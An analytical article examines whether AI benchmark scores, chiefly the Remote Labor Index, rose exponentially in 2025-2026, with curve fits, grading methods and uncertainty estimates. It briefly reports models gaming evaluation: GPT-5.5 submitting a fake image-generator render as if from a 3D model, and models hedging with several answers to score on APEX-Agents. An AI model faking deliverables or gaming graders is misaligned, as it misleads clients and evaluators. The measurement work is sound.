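# Benchmark evidence for exponential gains in AI capability in 2025 and 2026

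## What the Center for AI Safety reported and what "exponential" means

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers give the same tasks to each new AI system and plot the best scores over time as a rough record of progress. On many benchmarks, these scores rose steeply in 2025 and 2026, and people often call the rise exponential. In mathematics, "exponential" has an exact meaning, narrower than "very fast", and checking whether a set of benchmark scores fits it takes some care.

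The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit whose stated mission is to reduce societal-scale risks from AI, wrote that two benchmarks "suggest AI capabilities have been improving exponentially in recent months". The claim appeared in issue 76 of its *AI Safety Newsletter*, published on July 6, 2026 and written by Laura Hiscott and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks. Most of the issue was about US government restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

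### The two claims and what CAIS inferred from them

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI systems on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, with people judging whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched it in October 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *AISN #76*, CAIS reported a score of 16.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5, about double that of the next-best model, though the center's results page, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, now lists 15.8%. CAIS took the rise to mean that the capabilities of leading models had "more than quadrupled in eight months", although the top score rose more than sixfold.

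The other benchmark is EdgeBench, which the Chinese technology company ByteDance introduced on July 2. It tracks how much an AI system improves at a task while working on it. According to CAIS, ByteDance chose tasks on which older and newer models do about equally well at the first attempt, then measured how quickly each model improved. CAIS reported that learning speed on this measure had doubled every three months. *EdgeBench* (2026) says "roughly" every three months and bases the figure on 18 of the benchmark's 134 tasks.

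CAIS wrote that if capabilities keep advancing along these two trends, there could be major implications for knowledge work, where companies already attribute significant layoffs to AI, and for society's ability to manage new risks from AI. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, from the center's public engagement team, cites the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas as finding that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, though a company's stated reason for a layoff is weak evidence that an AI system now does the work.

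Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, read the RLI numbers in much the same way. In *Import AI 464*, he asked what happens to online employment when the score reaches 80%. He bet that AI systems are gaining economically useful abilities faster than people are finding new things that only people can do.

CAIS has a stake in one of the two benchmarks. It built the RLI with Scale AI, whose staff run the human evaluations, and it uses the index in its public campaigning about job loss. That is a reason to examine how the scores were produced, but not to dismiss them. The results page that announced the rise also states that none of the three Fable 5 projects displayed there would pass as finished work.

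### Agents, scaffolds and the frontier

Both benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or desktop programs. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question with text, an agent can open a client's files, write a program, run it, check the output and try again, for hours if necessary.

A model cannot do this alone. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. For the July results, CAIS ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex CLI, the companies' own scaffolds, which programmers use every day. CAIS added a tool that lets the agent take a screenshot, click or type, and take another screenshot. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a better scaffold can raise the score with no change to the model.

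The frontier is the best-scoring model, or the few best, at a given date. Claims about the pace of AI progress usually concern the frontier, which is awkward to analyze as a statistical series. Its score can only rise or stay flat, because a worse new model doesn't lower the record. The score also rises in jumps, when a better model is released and tested, so a year of rapid progress may provide only a few points for fitting a curve.

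### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Written in terms of doublings:

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here x₀ is the starting value, t is the time since then, and T is the doubling time. If T is six months, the quantity doubles in six months, quadruples in a year and grows to sixteen times its starting value in two years. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, the points lie on a straight line.

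Two measurements are enough to calculate T. If the quantity is x₁ at time t₁ and x₂ at time t₂, then

T = (t₂ − t₁) · ln 2 / ln(x₂/x₁)

Suppose a machine sorts 10 parcels a minute in January and 35 a minute nine months later. The ratio is 3.5, whose natural logarithm is about 1.253, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The doubling time T is therefore 9 × 0.693 / 1.253, or about five months.

The formula returns a doubling time for any two rising numbers, even if the growth between them was linear. Finding evidence against exponential growth takes at least a third measurement. Halfway through those nine months, a machine improving exponentially would sort 18.7 parcels a minute, while one improving by the same amount every month would sort 22.5. That difference is easy to measure with a stopwatch. It is often much harder to distinguish the two kinds of growth using benchmark scores, because the scores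 carry several points of random error and come from whatever models happened to be out at the time.

### Fast, exponential, accelerating

*AISN #76*, from CAIS, described the same results as "rapid" improvement, progress that "is accelerating" and "exponential trends". These are three different claims. Progress is rapid if the gains are large for the time they take, exponential if the doubling time stays constant, and accelerating, in the strict sense, if the doubling time shrinks. The invented series below, for a quantity with no upper limit, show how much the three can differ.

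| Growth | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | Doubling time, from first quarter to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady additions | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | lengthens from 3 to 9.3 months |
| Exponential | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | stays at 3 months |
| Accelerating | 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 72 | shrinks from 5.1 to 1.5 months |

The steady series is ahead of the other two for at least nine months, but it is not exponential. Exponential growth can also be slow. For example, savings at 2% interest grow exponentially and take 35 years to double.

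An exponential does accelerate in the ordinary sense, since each gain is larger than the last (2, then 4, then 8, then 16), and CAIS may have meant only that. But forecasts depend on whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. A constant doubling time of three months means a sixteenfold rise every year. If the doubling time is shrinking, the rise will exceed that forecast and every later one that assumes a constant doubling time. ByteDance's doubling time of three months comes from a single straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it is constant and is no evidence that the doublings are getting closer together.

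Some writers distinguish exponential growth from acceleration beyond it. In Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an AI safety researcher describes exponential improvement so far and treats a possible recent "bending upward" of the curve as a separate, more doubtful claim. The research group Epoch AI tested for such a bend in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It took the logarithm of one measure that was already growing exponentially, so that steady exponential growth became a straight line, and counted only a steeper curve as acceleration. Exponential growth in the logarithm therefore means double-exponential growth in the original measure.

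### Why a percentage cannot keep doubling

The RLI score is a percentage, so it cannot pass 100%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every three months would reach 100% in about 17 months, and the doubling has to stop well before then. Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, are already too high to double again. By Clark's account, the best models scored about 30% in July 2025 and more recent ones about 75%. Another rise by the same factor would take the score to nearly 190%.

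The usual model for growth toward a ceiling is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and m is the moment at which the score reaches half the ceiling. At that moment, the inflection point, the score is rising fastest in points per month, and from then on it slows. Far below the ceiling the curve is almost exactly an exponential with doubling time ln 2 / k. Here are the two side by side, both starting at 2%, with an initial doubling time of about three months and a ceiling of 100%:

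| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 16.0% | 32.0% | 64.0% | impossible |
| Logistic | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 24.6% | 39.5% | 56.6% |

After nine months the curves are two points apart. On a benchmark with 200 tasks, a score of about 15% has a standard error of about 2.5 points from the choice of tasks alone, so the score can't show which curve produced it. The gap becomes clear only at 12 or 15 months. The curves in the table separate because a logistic curve's growth rate, in percent per month, is k multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling that remains. At a score of 15% the logistic curve has lost 15% of its initial growth rate, and at 50% it has lost half.

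Scores on older benchmarks have followed a full S-curve, including the flattening at the top. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares several curves for the record scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A logistic curve fitted best on both, and the records are now 94% on MMLU and 92% on GPQA Diamond. The logistic curve fitted only slightly better than the Gompertz curve, which is also S-shaped, so the results support a curve that flattens but offer little support for the logistic formula in particular.

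A benchmark score can flatten while systems keep improving, and it can also look exponential while capability rises only linearly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treats a score as a logistic function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. If capability rises in equal steps from four units below the difficulty to the same level, and the slope is one, the scores are 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%. The score more than doubles at each of the first three steps, so the rise looks exponential. Ho and colleagues chose the formula for its simplicity and grant that no single number captures what a model can do. Still, if something like it holds, steady progress should produce an exponential-looking rise while scores are low.

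Lewis (2026) goes further, arguing in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, one cannot say how fast capability is growing. A claim that capability has doubled also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks (20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C). Even when a score has doubled, a further argument is needed to show that the systems became twice as capable. CAIS did not give one when it moved from RLI scores to capabilities that had "more than quadrupled".

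### Early data and the shape of the curve

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, devised the time horizon as a measure with no ceiling. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 50% of the time. METR found that it grows exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 frontier models. The curve matched the data closely, and its inflection point, June 6, 2025, had already passed when the paper came out. The paper fitted the curve to the raw times, which gives the newest models the most weight, whereas METR fitted a line to the logarithms, so the two fits are hard to compare. The paper's stated aim was only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and it called continued exponential growth plausible.

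The S-curve soon failed too. Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model released after the analysis scored above it. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that the early part of the curve can't show when. He notes that forecasters of solar power predicted a leveling-off year after year while deployment kept growing. His argument seems right, and it also applies to claims of exponential growth. A few rising points can't show whether a trend is about to bend, or whether it is exponential rather than the lower part of an S-curve. Answering either question requires more data or some knowledge of what is driving the rise.

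The available evidence is of different kinds. In the RLI, people compare an agent's work with a professional's, so a success would matter to a paying client, but the result is a percentage that is still close to zero. EdgeBench measures the points an agent gains during timed runs in which it gets feedback and tries again. Time horizons and indices that combine many benchmarks have no 100% ceiling, but they depend on assumptions about how to build the scale. Observations of real work, inside companies and on the freelance market, take longer to arrive than test scores, but they are the only direct check on whether higher scores change what people get done with AI or what they still pay other people to do.

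## How the Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects

Each project in the Remote Labor Index is a job that a professional has already finished, usually for a paying client, and the AI agent gets the same instructions and files. Scale AI, one of the index's two developers, said freelance work was practical to use because each project is self-contained and has a clear brief and a price.

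### Where the 240 projects came from

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the projects for *Remote Labor Index* mainly by advertising on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers, in each job category that suited the test. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had earned an average of about $23,000 on the site, and paid about $41 for each sample of past work. This brought in 550 projects. After discarding the unsuitable ones, such as projects in file formats that evaluators couldn't view, the team ended up with 240. A few dozen of these came from outside Upwork, mostly digital work that the team found online and used with permission.

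The projects span 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including 3D modeling, audio production and graphic design. Each consists of a brief, input files and the finished work that the professional delivered to the client. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The longest took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500.

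The projects are worth $143,991 in total. The freelancers reported the prices and hours themselves, and sometimes estimated a fair price. Mazeika and colleagues publish a measure called "dollars earned", which could jump when an agent completes a single job, because the most expensive project makes up about 16% of the total. Manus, the leading agent at launch, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the money, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

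The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work (such as local photography), work that involves interacting with clients (such as tutoring), and work that needs a team (such as project management). It also excludes work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It has no mobile or desktop apps because evaluators view everything in a web browser.

Content writing and related categories were the only ones the team excluded based on difficulty. AI could already do many of those projects, so they would have revealed little. Excluding them makes sense for a test of future progress, but it lowers the automation rate, which is the share of projects on which an agent at least matches the professional. Leaving out work with clients and teams probably raises the rate, since that work is likely harder for agents. The rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share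 of all freelance work that AI can do.

The team published only ten of the projects, to keep the rest out of AI training data. On its leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Scale AI describes the scores as based on the 230 private projects. But the published percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240 (8.33% is 20 of 240), so the scores seem to include the ten public projects too.

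### From a client's brief to a verdict

One project is to redesign an apartment. The client wants three designs for the bathroom, with a wall-hung toilet in a marked place, and six furniture layouts for the whole apartment. The input files include a scanned floor plan from the property register, a close-up plan of the bathroom, photographs and extra measurements. The professional's reported time was 22 hours, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

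The brief requires at least three images of each bathroom design, one of them from above, along with the 3D model and a sheet of materials. The furniture layouts must give sizes in feet and inches, although the original plan is metric. For the chosen layout, the client also wants plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The designer must also trace the old floor plan into a clean technical drawing. In the 2025 tests, the agents received the whole brief at once and could not ask questions.

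In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety showed three AI models' attempts at this project. Newer models drew more accurate floor plans and built more detailed 3D models. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, but its version was still not good enough to pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive but fake render of the bathroom. Software should compute a render from the 3D model so that it shows the same room the builder will measure, but GPT-5.5's picture came from an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, which anyone who looked only at the pictures could have missed.

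A ring design in the same update had a subtler problem. The client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked crude and rounded up close.

### How people score the work

Evaluators read the brief, look through the input files and compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's. They then choose one of three ratings and justify it in writing:

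1. The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The agent's work meets the second standard and is also better overall than the professional's.

Ratings of 2 and 3 both count as a success. Three evaluators judge independently, and the majority decides. They judge as a "reasonable client" would, to keep personal taste out of the verdict. If the professional's own work has small flaws, evaluators must forgive similar flaws in the agent's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still be unprofessional, particularly in design.

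The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judgment when almost every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject almost everything.

The team's audits are better evidence. Successes were so rare that the team could recheck all of them by hand, which guards against scores that are too high. To look for work that evaluators had wrongly failed, two of the researchers judged a random deliverable from each of 50 projects and found none. But with such a small sample, this result is still consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, evaluators would have wrongly failed more than twice as many projects as the best agent passed.

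Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict, with a suggested maximum of 20. They could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, and in 2025 such flaws were often obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expected judging to take longer, and agreement to fall, as agents improved. They suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. If evaluators short of time miss flaws in better-looking work, human verdicts too could become more generous with each new model, which would inflate the trend.

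### Why agents failed in 2025

The team also went through about 400 evaluations to see what had gone wrong. Some deliverables had several problems at once.

| Problem | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between parts | 14.8% |

One video lasted 8 seconds, though the client had asked for 8 minutes. Some drawings looked like a child's, and one house looked different from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data retrieval. Agents separated vocals from music and wrote code for interactive charts, and Manus made two acceptable Halloween advertisements for a food business.

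Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that could not check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. Some of these problems are much easier to fix than others. An agent that opened its files before submitting them would catch many of the corrupted ones, even if it were no better at design.

### What the Elo score adds

All failures count the same in the automation rate. An agent that used to deliver an empty folder and now delivers a nearly acceptable video has improved a lot, but it scores zero on that project both times. The RLI therefore also has an Elo score, a type of rating best known from chess.

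For the Elo score, evaluators see two agents' work on the same project, next to the professional's. They choose which is closer to something a client would accept, and which is better overall. Overall quality decides the comparison only if both agents have completed the project. A statistical model then turns all the comparisons into one rating per agent, R, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

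The professionals' Elo rating is fixed at 1,000. In 2025, Manus had 509 points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, so Manus should win about 64% of their comparisons. Their automation rates were 2.5% and 0.8%, a difference of four projects. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent ranked third out of six by Elo but fifth by automation rate, with three successes compared with five for each of the agents tied for second. With so few successes, the Elo ranking is probably the better guide to which agent is stronger. Newer models also generally had higher Elo ratings than older ones, even when every automation rate was close to zero.

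Elo ratings also have weaknesses. Evaluators gave the same answer in only 56.9% of cases, when random answers would match 33% of the time, though they rarely chose opposite winners. The gap between agents and professionals is also less reliable than the gaps among agents. Manus's rating implies it would beat the professional on nearly 6% of projects, more than twice the rate at which evaluators judged its work at least as good as the professional's.

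Every 120-point gain in Elo doubles an agent's odds of winning. If an agent's Elo rose by the same amount each month, its chance of beating the professional would follow a logistic curve, and its automation rate, while still low, would double at regular intervals.

### Replacing the human judges with AI

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried using an AI agent as an automated judge. The judge opened both deliverables in real software, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. CAIS set the judge's pass mark using four older models, so that their overall pass rate matched the 3.3% found by human evaluators. It then applied the same judge to two newer models.

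| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order, although this is based on a handful of models. CAIS concluded that an automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute ability.

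That conclusion seems too generous if "relative progress" includes the speed of a trend, because this judge's error grew as the models improved. A constant error, such as passing twice as much work as people did for every model, would leave the doubling time unchanged. Human evaluators found that Opus 4.8 succeeded 2.5 times as often as the older models, or 1.3 doublings, while the judge's grades put the increase at 5.7 times, or 2.5 doublings. Grading by this judge would therefore make the doubling time seem about half as long as it really is.

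CAIS attributes the error to the judge's own limits. Evaluating a 3D project properly means opening it in professional software and examining it, which is the sort of work agents still do badly. A judge that can't do this will miss a fake like GPT-5.5's bathroom. The match on the older models doesn't count against this explanation, because CAIS had tuned the pass mark to produce that match.

Another benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor, the company that created it, runs a marketplace for expert workers. An AI judge checked each answer against a short list of criteria and agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts.

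*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July, models had begun to give several answers to questions that have only one. The criteria checked only whether the right answer was present, so hedging raised the score. Mercor withheld the scores of models that did this, rewrote tasks and built a judge that gives such answers no credit. With the new judge, some older models' scores fell by more than 20%, while most of the newest models' scores did not fall. This shows that a judge can be accurate on one generation of models and fail on the next, although the error did not simply favor newer models, as the error in the RLI experiment did.

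In June, before the repair, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gave Fable 5's score on APEX-Agents as 45.0%. In September its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 68.6% on the revised version, but Bennett and colleagues say that clearer tasks had raised scores overall. The two scores therefore can't go on the same trend line, and neither can the 82.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in Mercor's *APEX newsletter*.

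### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, gives a far more flattering picture of AI at work. For it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals in 44 occupations write 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals then compared AI and human work on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons, in the same season in which the best agent on the RLI managed 2.5%. Brand and Burnham set the benchmarks side by side in February 2026:

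| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main kind of work | Design, video, audio, 3D models | Banking, consulting, corporate law | Research and writing |
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Experts, who made them hard for AI | Experts |
| Files the agent gets | Only those it needs | Many irrelevant ones too | Only those it needs |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
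| Graded by | People | AI | People |
| Top score | 4% | 30% | 74% |

It's doubtful that the gap arose because GDPval's instructions are more detailed. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, offered this explanation early on, contrasting GDPval's precise prompts with the "underspecified" briefs of real freelance clients. Patwardhan and colleagues did find that models performed worse when a prompt left out context. But the RLI team checked that each brief and its files contained everything necessary, and the client in the apartment project even specified the width of the images in pixels.

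The scoring rules don't explain the gap either, because they should make RLI scores higher, if anything. An AI exactly as good as the professionals would win about half of its GDPval comparisons, apart from ties. It would probably pass most RLI projects, because work of equal quality counts as a success there.

The choice of tasks is a better explanation for much of the difference between 4% and 74%. Most GDPval tasks call for text or office documents, which models handle well, while most RLI projects call for visual or audio work. RLI also excludes the writing categories where AI was already strong.

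That choice also affects the apparent shape of progress. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the scores of OpenAI's models on GDPval had risen roughly linearly. The same underlying progress could produce both that trend and a faster-than-linear rise on the RLI, because a logistic curve steepens at first and is nearly straight in the middle.

The table compares two Anthropic models to show how much the measured gain between them depends on the benchmark. It combines the scores above with scores from a leaderboard for which Mercor added its own tasks to GDPval. The last column gives the change in the odds (successes divided by failures), which partly corrects for the fact that scores can't exceed 100%.

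| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 8.3% | 15.8% | 2.1 |
| APEX-Agents, June 2026 | 42.5% | 45.0% | 1.1 |
| GDPval, public tasks | 84.5% | 78.6% | 0.7 |
| GDPval, Mercor's extension | 58.9% | 65.3% | 1.3 |

Fable 5 looks like a large advance on the RLI, but its lead on APEX-Agents is within the margin of error, and it is behind on GDPval's public tasks. The RLI result may reflect a real gain in visual and technical work that the other benchmarks barely test, though Fable 5 also had a larger budget per project there. Either way, the near-doubling from one model to the next on the RLI does not carry over to professional work in general. Both models also did much worse on Mercor's extension than on the public tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the public ones. The risk of such tuning is a good reason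 for the RLI to keep most of its projects private.

OpenAI has since also moved toward longer projects. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes an internal second version of GDPval, with complex workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting and design.

### What a high score would mean

Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs. The agent gets one fixed set of instructions and hands in one set of results. It doesn't have to find out what a client really wants, respond to feedback or follow a company's policies. They expect something closer to what has happened in programming, where people now spend less time doing the work themselves and more time delegating and checking it.

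Their argument is stronger for office jobs than for freelancing, where projects are often small and separate. They acknowledge that a clean set of files is more realistic for a freelance project than for office work. But clients can usually ask freelancers for changes, and the RLI does not test whether an agent can make them.

Mazeika and colleagues also caution that an agent that scores 100% might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. They note that they did not adjust prices for inflation, so the projects would probably cost more today. Scale AI adds that future models might train on the ten public projects, and that the cost of human evaluation makes it difficult to test new agents often.

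## Remote Labor Index scores since October 2025 and what produced the rise

By October 2026, the best AI agents could complete about a fifth of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), or about 48, to a professional standard. This figure comes from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, which is based on an interview with Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and first author of the RLI paper. It applies to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the article doesn't include their names or exact scores. When the benchmark launched a year earlier, the best agent completed six projects, and Mazeika recalls nearly everything the agents made as "complete garbage".

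### The record scores

The latest exact scores are a few months older. This table gives the records from Scale AI's leaderboard as of July 23, 2026.

| Agent | Model released | Score | Projects out of 240 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | March 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2–5.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.75% | 9 | 2.0–7.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 | 2.3–7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6.25% | 15 | 3.8–10.1% |
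| Opus 4.8 | by June 2026 | 8.33% | 20 | 5.5–12.5% |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8–21.0% |

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) covered Fable 5's release in its June 17 newsletter. Opus 4.8 came out after Opus 4.6 and at most about four months before Fable 5. CAIS tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under new conditions and published their scores together.

Newer models did not always do better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed only three projects and ranked behind much older systems, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

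The pace also differs between companies. OpenAI's count rose from four projects with GPT-5 in August 2025 to six with GPT-5.2 in December and 15 with GPT-5.5 in April, doubling every four months or slightly more. Anthropic's rose from five projects with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 38 with Fable 5 in June, doubling in just under three months on average.

### Why Fable 5's score changed from 16.1% to 15.8%

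When CAIS first announced a score for Fable 5, evaluators had judged its work on only 218 of the 240 projects. The US government had restricted access to the model before the test was complete. CAIS's *AISN #77* attributes the restriction to national security concerns about the model's cyber capabilities.

Fable 5's score of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 35 out of 240, or 14.6%, still far ahead of Opus 4.8. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that, according to CAIS, the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so there was no reason to expect a large change in the score.

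That article still gave 16.1% on July 12, but by July 23 the leaderboard listed 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. Unless evaluators also changed some earlier verdicts, Fable 5 completed three of the last 22 projects (13.6%), close to its rate on the rest. The correction barely changes the trend, but the lower figure is better to use because it covers the same projects as the other models' scores.

### How fast the score doubled

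Fable 5 completed 6.3 times as many projects as Manus, which is 2.66 doublings. Mazeika and colleagues published the index on October 28, 2025, and CAIS reported Fable 5's score in its newsletter on July 6, 2026, about 8.2 months later. The highest number of completed projects therefore doubled every 3.1 months on average.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says that the frontier "more than quadrupled" in under eight months, a figure that is hard to reproduce. Its results page gives two earlier scores, 2.5% at launch and 4.17% for the previous leader, Opus 4.6. Measured from launch, the claim is true but understates the rise. Measured from Opus 4.6, the score rose by a factor of 3.8, with about four months between that model's release and the new leader's. Only Opus 4.5's record of nine projects gives a factor just above four, and CAIS left that model off its chart.

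The doubling time also depends on how one dates the scores. Manus produced most of its work for the test in June 2025, according to Mazeika and colleagues. Counting from then to Fable 5's release in June 2026 gives a doubling time of 4.5 months. October is still a fair starting date for the frontier, because Sonnet 4.5 had come out at the end of September and had not beaten Manus. But the estimate is imprecise, since a reasonable change of date can move it by almost half.

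Chance adds more uncertainty. Scale AI gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate, so the table uses the Wilson interval, a standard choice for percentages close to zero. For a success rate p on n projects, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It treats the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work and gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result. For Manus this range is very wide in relative terms, because a few projects more or less would have changed its score by half.

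The uncertainty in the doubling time follows from the uncertainty in the ratio of the two scores. The natural logarithm of 38/6 is 1.85, and its standard error is about

√(1/6 − 1/240 + 1/38 − 1/240) ≈ 0.43

The 95% range for the logarithm is therefore about 1.00 to 2.69, which corresponds to a 2.7- to 14.7-fold rise in the success rate and a doubling time of 2.1 to 5.7 months. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from Manus having completed only six projects. The true range is probably a little narrower, since both agents attempted the same projects. If Fable 5 completed all six that Manus did, the doubling time would be 2.2 to 5.1 months.

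The starting score may also have been too high, because a record is the best of several uncertain scores and so tends to include some good luck. At launch, the six agents completed between two and six projects each, which is too small a spread to show that Manus was the best. If Manus led by luck, the true starting score was lower and the rise since then was larger.

The July end point depends heavily on one model, Fable 5. Without it, the record would have been Opus 4.8's 20 projects, and the doubling time from launch would have been 4.7 months.

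### Testing the trend against the October score

An exponential curve through the launch and July scores passes 100% in mid-March 2027. A logistic curve through the same two points, with a ceiling of 100%, starts to fall below the exponential curve within months. The table compares both curves with a straight line and with agents' actual scores.

| | February 2026 | Mid-October 2026 | Early December 2026 |
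|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.2% | 33% | 48% |
| Logistic | 5.4% | 30% | 39% |
| Straight line | 7.8% | 21% | 24% |
| Best reported score | 4.2% | about 20% | – |

The October score is far below the exponential curve and well below the logistic one. The 95% interval for 48 successes out of 240 is 15.4% to 25.5%, so chance in the choice of projects can't easily explain a gap this large. The straight line is closest to the October score, but it does worst in February, when its prediction is just above the interval for Opus 4.6.

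The record rose by only about a quarter from July to October. If that growth were exponential, the doubling time would be nearly ten months. This estimate is very rough, because "around a fifth" could mean 18% or 22%, which would give doubling times of 18 months or seven months, respectively.

Growth over the whole year could still have been exponential at a slower rate. The rise from 2.5% to 20% is three doublings in about 11.6 months, or one every 3.9 months. A curve with that doubling time gives 4.5% in February, close to Opus 4.6's score, and 11% in July, between Opus 4.8's score and Fable 5's. It would pass 100% in July 2027. If so, Fable 5 was unusually far ahead of the trend in July, and the other models have since caught up with it. OpenAI's results are consistent with this, since its best score more than tripled, from 6.25% with GPT-5.5 to about 20%, within roughly six months of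 that model's release.

An S-shaped curve can also fit the launch, July and October scores exactly if its ceiling is allowed to vary, and the ceiling is then about 23%. Three scores are too few to locate a ceiling or rule one out, so this fit is not good evidence that AI agents will never complete a quarter of the projects.

The October figure may also leave out the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, and the leaderboard still had no score for it two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra was out by mid-September, according to the archive of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. If the October scores are for models from the summer, agents based on newer ones might already have done better. Exact scores with model names and test dates would show whether that is the case.

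### A curve or a step

The Center for AI Safety wrote in *AISN #77* on July 21 about what might happen if progress in remote work "continues to accelerate". Scores up to then do appear to have accelerated. The record score rose at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months from the launch to Opus 4.6's release in February, and one about every two months from then to Fable 5's release in June.

With the October score included, the record score rose slowly until February, very fast from then until the summer, and slowly again afterwards. That is roughly a step, and most of it comes from the results that CAIS published in July.

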